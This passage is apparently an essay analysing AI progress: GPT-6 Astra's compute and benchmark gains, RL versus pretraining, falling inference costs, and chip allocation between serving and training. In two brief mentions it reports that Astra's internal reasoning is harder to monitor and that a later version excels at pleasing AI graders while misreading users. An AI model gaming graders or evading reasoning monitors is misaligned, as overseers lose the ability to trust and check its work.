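Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double this, and a large share of RL would lower it. Astra's training compute was therefore probably in the same range as Grok 4's and may have been somewhat larger. Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5 was almost certainly right, since OpenAI calls Astra its largest run. But Astra did much better than Grok 4 with what may have been a similar amount of compute, so better methods must explain a good part of the progress between them.

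OpenAI's table of results compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model from July. These are some of the largest and smallest differences:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Attacks on software flaws found June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| AutomationBench, multi-step office work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
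| DeepSWE, software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench, biology | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

A gain of 42 points on one test but less than half a point on a broad index looks more like targeted training than a general improvement from pretraining. OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments, which fits the result on office work. However, OpenAI's choice of tests may exaggerate the contrast, and losses in some areas of a broad index can offset gains in others.

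Other evidence also suggests a better base model. The earlier project *Think Fast* tested how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, found that without written reasoning Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because it solved nearly all of the tasks, and the plausible range is 8 minutes to an hour.

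Longer thinking can't explain that result. A larger network does more calculation for each token and could solve more of a problem before it writes anything. That explanation would favour pretraining. RL may also have taught Astra to do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI says the model can solve problems with fewer written steps and that this is one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor.

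The software around a model can matter as much as its training. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The 37-point difference needed no further training, so a larger training run can't account for all of the higher score.

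OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from late November, finds that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants, and that it is very good at producing work an AI grader would rate highly. Those are familiar side effects of RL with imperfect graders, which suggests that RL remained an important source of OpenAI's gains after the larger run, although one reviewer's impressions can't show how much of the gains came from RL.

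### A steady trend with changing causes

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, in a straight line, according to Epoch AI. Another of its analyses, using an earlier starting point, gives about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. The rate barely changed when developers returned to larger models:

| From | To | Gain in points | Points per year |
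|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 8.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3.9 | 15 |

The agreement is closer than the data can support. The last interval covers only three months, its gain is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in each score, and no model released in the following seven weeks beat Fable 5. If the first row started with the full version of o1, in December 2024, the rate up to GPT-5 would be about 11 points a year. The table rules out a collapse in progress during either phase, but it can't show whether the rate changed modestly between them.

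Each of the three views can explain the trend. In the first year, scores rose quickly while the best models stayed small, which fits the view that RL and inference compute can replace larger pretraining runs. Ord's argument implies that such gains would run short and that developers would have to find them elsewhere, and in 2026 they did train larger models. If RL and pretraining depend on each other, progress should be steady when developers increase first one and then the other.

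A rough calculation shows why the trend probably needed more than RL. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months and caused the whole rise of 14 points a year, each tenfold increase added just under 5 points. If its growth then slowed to fivefold a year, in line with total training compute, RL would add about 3 points a year. Scores kept rising at the old rate in 2026, so unless RL compute was still growing extremely fast, something else was also raising them. Other causes could include larger base models, better RL methods and a wider range of training environments.

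The effect of reasoning models is uncertain. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year on average, compared with 14 for the frontier since o1, but this comparison overstates the effect of reasoning because the lower average includes a very slow first year. The best score without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The first year was slow partly because competitors were catching up with GPT-4, which was so far ahead when it appeared that it led the index for about a year, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes.

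Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several explanations of the faster progress by checking how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall across the ECI, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. However, several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well. RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute arrived within a few months of each other, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

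A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. However, it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works best, so progress in other kinds of work may have been slower than the ECI suggests.

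Data from real work give some support to that suspicion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, compares forecasts based partly on ECI scores with OpenAI's records of the research tasks its models complete internally. Between June and October, the length of task the models could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than forecast. Astra came out during those months, so neither the larger run nor the RL that followed it helped as much in practice as the benchmark scores suggest.

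## Whether long reasoning becomes cheap fast enough

Ord's main worry about long reasoning is that it adds to the cost of every answer, while a training run is a one-off cost. *How well does RL scale* points out that leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so answers about 30 times as long would multiply the larger of the two costs.

If long reasoning stays expensive, customers will buy it only for their most valuable work. If its price falls quickly enough, each new ability will be expensive for a year or two before becoming cheap.

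### What an agent costs per hour of human work

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizons have grown exponentially for years. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that over seven years models also grew about 4,000 times larger and came to write about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. He asks what has happened to their hourly cost:

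hourly cost = cost of one attempt at a task ÷ hours a skilled person needs for it

If time horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the best models become worse value compared with people, even as they handle longer tasks.

METR's total spending can't settle this, because METR keeps running each model until extra compute stops helping, and sometimes long after that. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the length of task each model could complete against the cost. A software engineer's cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task, at $120 an hour or more. The models' costs rise much faster as they near their limits:

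| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

With GPT-5, one attempt at a 45-minute task cost about $10 and one attempt at a two-hour task cost $240. The two-hour task is less than three times as long but cost about 25 times as much. An engineer would also have charged about $240 for the two-hour task, and GPT-5 failed at half of these tasks.

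Models that could do longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and he expects practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend. One chart with a few models is weak evidence for a trend over time, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. He also suspected that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's, which could make them look several times too expensive. The steep rise in cost near each model's limit is better supported, because a wrong price per token would shift a model's whole curve without changing its shape.

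### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. His figures therefore give the price of a new ability at launch. To see how that price changes, Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at a high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at a low one. Each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate of the general trend, 5 to 10 times a year.

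Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar range with far more data. For models from April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the cost of running each benchmark by multiplying the tokens a model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell. It fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on OTIS Mock AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified.

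The last figure is the most relevant to Ord's worry about long software tasks, but also the least certain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32 times, so the price of a given level of software engineering performance may not have fallen at all. All three figures are well below most of the range of 9 to 900 times a year in earlier research by Epoch AI. That research measured the price per token, so it did not account for the longer answers of reasoning models.

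In September 2026, Emberson and Roodman published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, an estimate for Epoch AI that does count the tokens. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Getting 81% of GPQA Diamond questions right cost about $0.30 per question with o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

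This estimate follows the cheapest model at every moment, so it describes a customer who keeps switching models. Developers may also have trained cheap models specifically for such tests. But the pattern over time supports Epoch AI's reply to Ord. The cost of achieving a given score fell by 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached it, and by 32% a quarter (between 4- and 5-fold a year) two years later.

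Epoch AI's reply to Ord imagines that the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly would charge $50,000. The price two years later depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly decline | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 times | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 13 times | $50,000 | $3,800 | $300 |

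Even at the slowest of these rates, a customer who waits two years saves 96%, but the remaining bill is still four times Epoch AI's $500.

### Where the savings come from

Some methods make each token cheaper to generate. A small model distilled from a larger one needs fewer operations per token. Better serving software also helps. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model spends less time fetching its parameters from memory. Other methods compress the stored calculations for earlier text or let the model skip most of them.

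Models can also write fewer tokens. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2 also used few tokens on FrontierMath, which saved enough to outweigh its higher price per token.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips have improved more for inference than their peak speed indicates, because inference depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that total capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times.

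Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each kind of cause contributed. They compared all models with open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any provider can offer them. They took the faster decline among all models as a sign that competition had cut profit margins, and they used an earlier estimate for chips. The factors multiply:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
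|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Better chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better models and software, including distillation | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Total yearly decline | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Competition can lower a price only until the seller's extra profit is gone. Excluding the effect of competition, the price falls by a factor of 4 to 5 a year on both tests, so the lower end of Epoch AI's range is safer for planning.

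Epoch AI also cautions that models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers distil them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Several of these savings also depend on continued progress in training. A developer needs a strong model before it can distil a cheaper one. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, so they need fewer tokens, but that RL does not seem to be the cause and that the improvement may require larger models. Some of the fall in inference prices therefore comes from training runs, possibly including larger pretraining runs, and isn't evidence that inference can replace them.

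### Why the newest abilities stay expensive

While the price of a given score fell, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They cite o3, which at its highest setting cost OpenAI about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The range of 3 to 18 is wide partly because only a handful of models set records on each benchmark.

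Both trends can continue together, and their combined effect on a customer with a fixed budget is easy to estimate. Suppose the cost of the best model rises g times a year and the cost of any fixed ability falls d times a year. Each year, the best ability the customer can afford advances by

12 × log d ÷ (log d + log g) months of frontier progress

This comes to about eight months with g at 3 and d at 10, and about four months with g at 18 and d at 5. The customer gets steadily better models, as Epoch AI argues, but falls four to eight months further behind the frontier every year, as Ord predicted.

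GPQA Diamond roughly fits this calculation, since progress was about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. On OTIS Mock AIME, models that cost up to $0.10 were only about three months behind those that cost up to $1. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may be the reason, because it improved mathematics and coding without directly making inference more expensive. If so, Ord's lag will be shorter in areas where developers have done the most RL.

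### Why the price per token is a poor guide

Zhu (2026) estimates in *The Price of Intelligence* that list prices per token, adjusted for the capability of the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year, or by a factor of only 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate covers the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level of capability, and it doesn't count how many tokens a model uses. On FrontierMath, the price per token roughly tripled while the cost of the same score fell by two-thirds, so a measure of token prices would have shown a rise instead of a fall.

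The average price customers pay is even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% over the last few weeks of that period, so some of the saving may come from businesses choosing weaker models. Lower token prices also don't necessarily reduce total spending, which Fortune reported in June had doubled since late 2025.

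A price per completed task would avoid these problems, but public data barely allow one. In August, the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* concluded that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu withdrew the result in November. The new estimates, also adjusted for capability, change sign depending on the months and the method:

| Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
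|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes zero. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study. Zhu's results therefore can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold decline.

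### When a person's wage is the better comparison

Whether a model is worth its price depends on what would otherwise do the work. If last year's model can already answer a question, the relevant comparison is that model's price rather than a person's wage. For a task that no earlier model could do, the alternative is usually a person, so even a high launch price may be a bargain. But the launch price may also be so high that the model is still too expensive after a rapid decline.

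Suppose an engineer who charges $120 an hour could build the interface in 40 hours, for $4,800, while the model costs $50,000. The model would become cheaper than the engineer after about a year if its cost fell tenfold a year, and after about a year and a half if it fell fivefold. If the engineer needed 500 hours, at a cost of $60,000, the model would already be cheaper.

Failures and checking add costs that don't fall with the price of tokens. Take GPT-5's two-hour task, which an engineer could do for $240. Suppose the engineer spends half an hour checking each attempt and does the task from scratch when the model fails, which happens half the time. With a tenfold yearly decline, the average cost per task is:

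| | Model | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $240 | $60 | $120 | $420 |
| After one year | $24 | $60 | $120 | $204 |
| After two years | $2 | $60 | $120 | $182 |

The first year's price cut makes the model worth using. The second year's saves only $22, and the customer would still pay $180 if the model were free. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would cut the two-year total to about $86. Once inference is this cheap, a customer with such tasks gains far more from a more reliable model than from another halving of prices.

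## How serving users competes with training for chips and power

A developer has a fixed number of chips at any moment, so chips used to answer customers' questions can't also be used to pretrain a model, generate rollouts or run experiments. Cheaper reasoning doesn't free any chips if customers respond by using more of it. How far RL and inference can replace larger pretraining runs therefore depends partly on how developers divide their chips and how quickly they can add more.

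### Where the compute goes

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented example. Epoch AI used press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Because OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. That brought research and development, including training, to $5 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total. The figures included a forecast for the last quarter and presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

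OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with 10% at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

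OpenAI could therefore have doubled the size of its final training runs in 2024 with another 7% of its compute budget, without taking any of the chips that served customers. Making the runs ten times larger would have used up the entire research and development budget.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* drew on leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified, and these are roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. TechSpot gives $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, which is probably largely inference. Research and development includes salaries as well as chips, so these totals don't show how compute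 was divided. The $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft is probably a better guide, and comparing it with the cost of revenue gives a split of about 59 to 41.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, from October 2026, gives newer figures. The table uses those in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in billions of dollars:

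| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The last two rows are Tom's Hardware's own estimates. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later, although revenue had risen 14-fold. Some of the rest is also inference, because Anthropic's staff run Claude for their own work. Such internal use is growing quickly in the industry. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

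Ord says that leading developers spend more on running models than on training them. This is true if training means only the final runs, but it was false for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in 2026 if training includes the research behind those runs. Consultancies' estimates of how much of the world's AI compute goes to inference can't settle the question, because they cover the whole industry, including the large share of compute that runs cloud customers' software or chooses posts and advertisements for social media.

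### What limits a chip that serves users

To serve a user, a model first processes the whole input in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long each stage takes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters.

At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can fetch 576,000 gigabytes a second from memory, so fetching the parameters once takes

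500 ÷ 576,000 seconds ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

When reading, the chips can use one fetch for thousands of tokens. When writing, they need a new one, shared by all the users, for every token. They must also fetch the stored calculations for each user's earlier text. With 100 users on the rack, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, Epoch AI's formulas give these times:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Fetching from memory |
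|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | 100 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Writing the answer | about 50 milliseconds | 918 milliseconds |

Arithmetic speed limits how fast the rack can read input, while memory speed limits how fast it can write output. Operators can overlap the two stages by using arithmetic capacity that is idle during writing to start reading the next requests. The rack's total output then rises with each added user, up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users only slows the service for everyone. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the input length.

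Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit 111 measured runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. It then calculated what all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they only served this AI model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

| Input tokens per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second |
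|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Increasing the input 16-fold reduces the output 40-fold. Coding agents send about 25,000 tokens per request on average, and a long session can reach several hundred thousand. If customers move from chatbots to agents, they can use up the world's capacity even if the models write no more than before.

### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

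For a model of fixed size, Epoch AI expects the capacity to serve users to grow about 3.4 times a year. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1 times a year, so arithmetic speed will eventually limit capacity. Demand seems to be growing much faster than capacity. The number of tokens Google processes has risen about tenfold in a year, as has an estimate for all providers by Exponential View, a technology newsletter.

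But demand starts well below capacity. Exponential View's estimate of demand comes to about 5 billion tokens a second. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for Google, about 560 million of these are output, which is a thirty-sixth of the capacity for short requests. If demand grows 10 times a year and capacity 3.4 times, demand would catch up in a little over three years. Setting aside half the chips for training would make that happen only about eight months sooner.

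The case for an earlier shortage rests on heavy use by software engineers. Epoch AI started from reports that Meta employees average about 1 million output tokens a day and that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi's prices. If every engineer in the world who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With very long inputs, the chips in the model could supply 500 million, which is more than twice the low estimate but only an eighth of the high one.

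The top of the range also assumes that engineers reached Apple's spending limit. The growth figures are hard to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing the tokens are. A tenfold rise in short search summaries from small models would strain the supply of chips far less than a tenfold rise in the use of coding agents. Prices also changed during the period, and better small models can take over work that used to need large ones. The tenfold figure is good evidence that use is growing quickly, but it is a poor basis for predicting when capacity will run out.

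In November, Epoch AI reported the growth of 4.6 times in agentic inference capacity and 2.6 times in raw compute mentioned earlier. These figures measure different things from the 3.4:

| What is growing | Times per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 |
| Total 8-bit computing power, November estimate | 2.6 |
| Total computing power, average since 2022 | 3.3 |
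| Capacity to serve a fixed model, May projection | 3.4 |
| Capacity to run agents, November estimate | 4.6 |
| Tokens processed | about 10 |

The May projection is close to 3.3, Epoch AI's figure for the average growth of total computing power since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, and sales have since slowed, so 2.6 is more plausible for raw compute now. The 4.6 figure combines chip sales with an index of how well the chips perform in use. By that measure, each unit of computing power ran about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

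Memory probably explains part of the difference. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the chips' fast memory with stored calculations, and operators have to move some of this data to slower storage. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, compared with 13.4 in the older GB200 rack, so it has room for more agents at once. Better serving software may account for some of the rest. Supply is still growing less than half as fast as the token counts, even at 4.6 times a year, but the gap widens about 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.9-fold.

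### Rationing in 2026

Developers' actions in 2026 are better evidence of a shortage than the token counts. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use Claude at other times. In April, it said that growth in consumer use had made its service less reliable, especially at peak hours, and announced a deal with Amazon for nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity by the end of the year. In its October filing, Anthropic said it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". The low share of compute that went to customers therefore partly reflects how much Anthropic could supply, rather than how much customers wanted to buy.

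The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Existing chips would normally lose value as better ones arrive, so a rise of that size suggests scarcity.

Memory is one cause. By May 2026, it made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That share could reflect more memory per chip as well as higher prices. Either way, expensive memory raises the cost of serving and rollouts more than that of pretraining, because generating tokens depends most on memory.

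Power limits all uses of AI chips, including training and serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January that the world's AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak demand. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes power and its cost as a growing constraint on AI capacity, and introduces a benchmark of how many agents a system can run per megawatt. A developer that can't get more electricity for a site can still increase its output by replacing old chips with more efficient ones or improving software, but it can't use the same chips at full power to serve more users and train more at the same time.

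### How serving pays for training

Serving customers uses chips that could otherwise train models, but the revenue also pays for future chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, or about 66% after partners' fees and marketing as well. The 85% came to $13.9 billion, more than twice what the company spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Its total compute spending was 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

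OpenAI was much further from paying for its research this way in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Fortune (2026). After its cost of revenue, it had about $5.6 billion left, less than a third of what it spent on research and development. Investors therefore paid for most of its research that year, though a growing customer base presumably made them more willing. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December, while GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, the company spent about $4 billion on inference compute against $6 billion of revenue.

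The chips that this money buys take a long time to arrive. Anthropic attributes its higher revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If demand rises unexpectedly, the company can rent more chips at short notice, but usually at a higher price, so in the short term customers and researchers compete for the same chips.

Moving all the chips that serve users to research and training would give an AI company a one-time gain equal to a few months' growth in training compute. Serving paying and free users took about a third of Anthropic's compute spending, so the move would give research and training about 50% more compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute grows that much in about three months. OpenAI's spending was split evenly between the two uses, so the same move would double its compute for research and training, which equals about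 five months' growth. Either company would lose the revenue that pays for future chips.

Some chips that serve users would not be useful for pretraining. Chips in a pretraining run have to finish each step together and exchange their results, so the slowest one delays the rest. Tom's Hardware, citing the brokerage Mirae Asset, reports that xAI moved its main training work from Colossus 1, which mixes several kinds of chip, to Colossus 2, which uses one generation. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1 for inference. The Mirae Asset report is a broker's interpretation, but the technical reason is sound.

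Generating rollouts is much more like serving users than pretraining is. The model can write each rollout independently, so a developer could generate them at several distant sites. Each site would need regular copies of the updated parameters and would send back finished text. The sites could use older or mixed chips and produce more rollouts at night, when fewer customers are active. RL therefore competes for more of the chips that serve customers than pretraining does, but it can also use capacity that customers leave idle.

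### How much each use should get

Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, derived a rule for dividing compute between training a model and running it. Suppose a developer can make up for β tenfold cuts in training compute with α tenfold increases in inference compute. Performance then depends on

(training compute)^α × (inference compute)^β

and the best share of the total for training is α/(α + β). In Erdil's example, replacing a tenfold increase in training takes 100 times more inference, so α is 2 and β is 1. With a budget of 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10²³ FLOP), the developer should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. An equal split would perform as well as an ideally divided budget of about 283, so it would waste less than 6% of the compute.

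The rule also gives a best share for each of the exchange rates that the earlier comparison of longer thinking and larger runs used:

| Inference worth a tenfold training increase | Best share for training |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 41% |
| 15 times | 54% |
| 32 times | 60% |
| 100 times | 67% |

The exchange rate varies 20-fold in this table, but the best share stays between two-fifths and two-thirds. A developer should therefore spend broadly similar amounts on training and inference, even if it doesn't know the rate precisely, as long as it can keep trading one for the other.

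OpenAI's figures fit Erdil's rule only if training includes experiments. In 2024, final training runs cost about $500 million and inference cost $1.8 billion, so training made up 22% of the two combined. If all research and development counts as training, its share rises to nearly three-quarters. Experiments also improve later models, but Erdil's formula omits them. His rule is therefore more useful for ruling out extreme splits than for deciding how many chips to move.

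Pope's rule of thumb that developers should spend about equally on pretraining and inference can be used to guess how much text they use in pretraining. At the 30% efficiency he suggested for generation, a generated token costs about as much as a pretraining token, so a model should generate about as many tokens for users as it was pretrained on.

Pope told Patel that a leading developer might serve 500 million tokens a second across all its models. He assumed that one model handles a tenth of that traffic for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens in total. He guessed that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give it only 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. By his estimate, the developer would train it on about 100 times as much text.

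Every input to this estimate is a guess. Patel had heard that developers use about 150 trillion tokens but had no firm source. The total is at least plausible, since pretraining such a model would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in the range of the largest known runs. If the model stayed in use for six months, the same reasoning would give three times as much text.

The direction of the argument is better supported than the number, because developers already train smaller models on more text to make serving cheaper, as MIRI notes. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) tested this approach with 47 models and reports that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Pope's model would have about 2,000. However, formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of additional text at extreme ratios.

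Extreme savings cost a great deal of training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could match the Chinchilla model's performance with a tenth of the inference compute by using about 100 times more training compute. With T for the original training cost and S for the original serving cost, this is cheaper only if

100T + 0.1S < T + S

so serving has to cost at least 110 times as much as training. Smaller savings take proportionally less extra training, because performance changes little near the compute-optimal point.

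RL strengthens the case for small models, since a developer has to run the model to produce rollouts as well as to serve users. But training on more text worsens the data shortage that Sutskever described. Pope's 200 trillion tokens would be about 14 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Heavy use can therefore make a larger pretraining run worthwhile even when it makes a larger model less practical, as long as the developer can find enough good text.

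### How much room developers have to grow

OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. That capacity rose about tenfold in two years, while computing power rose faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more calculation with the same electricity.

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing power:

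| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI put the world's working total at about 16 million, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. That gives the five developers about 38%. If the delay is six months, the working total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both also use their chips for other services and Google rents many to outside customers.

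OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20% of the total, so they can still grow faster than the total by taking chips from others. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and forecast internally that it would have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed deals worth about $800 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but most of the others bind it for years. Its training plans therefore depend on selling far more inference than it does now.

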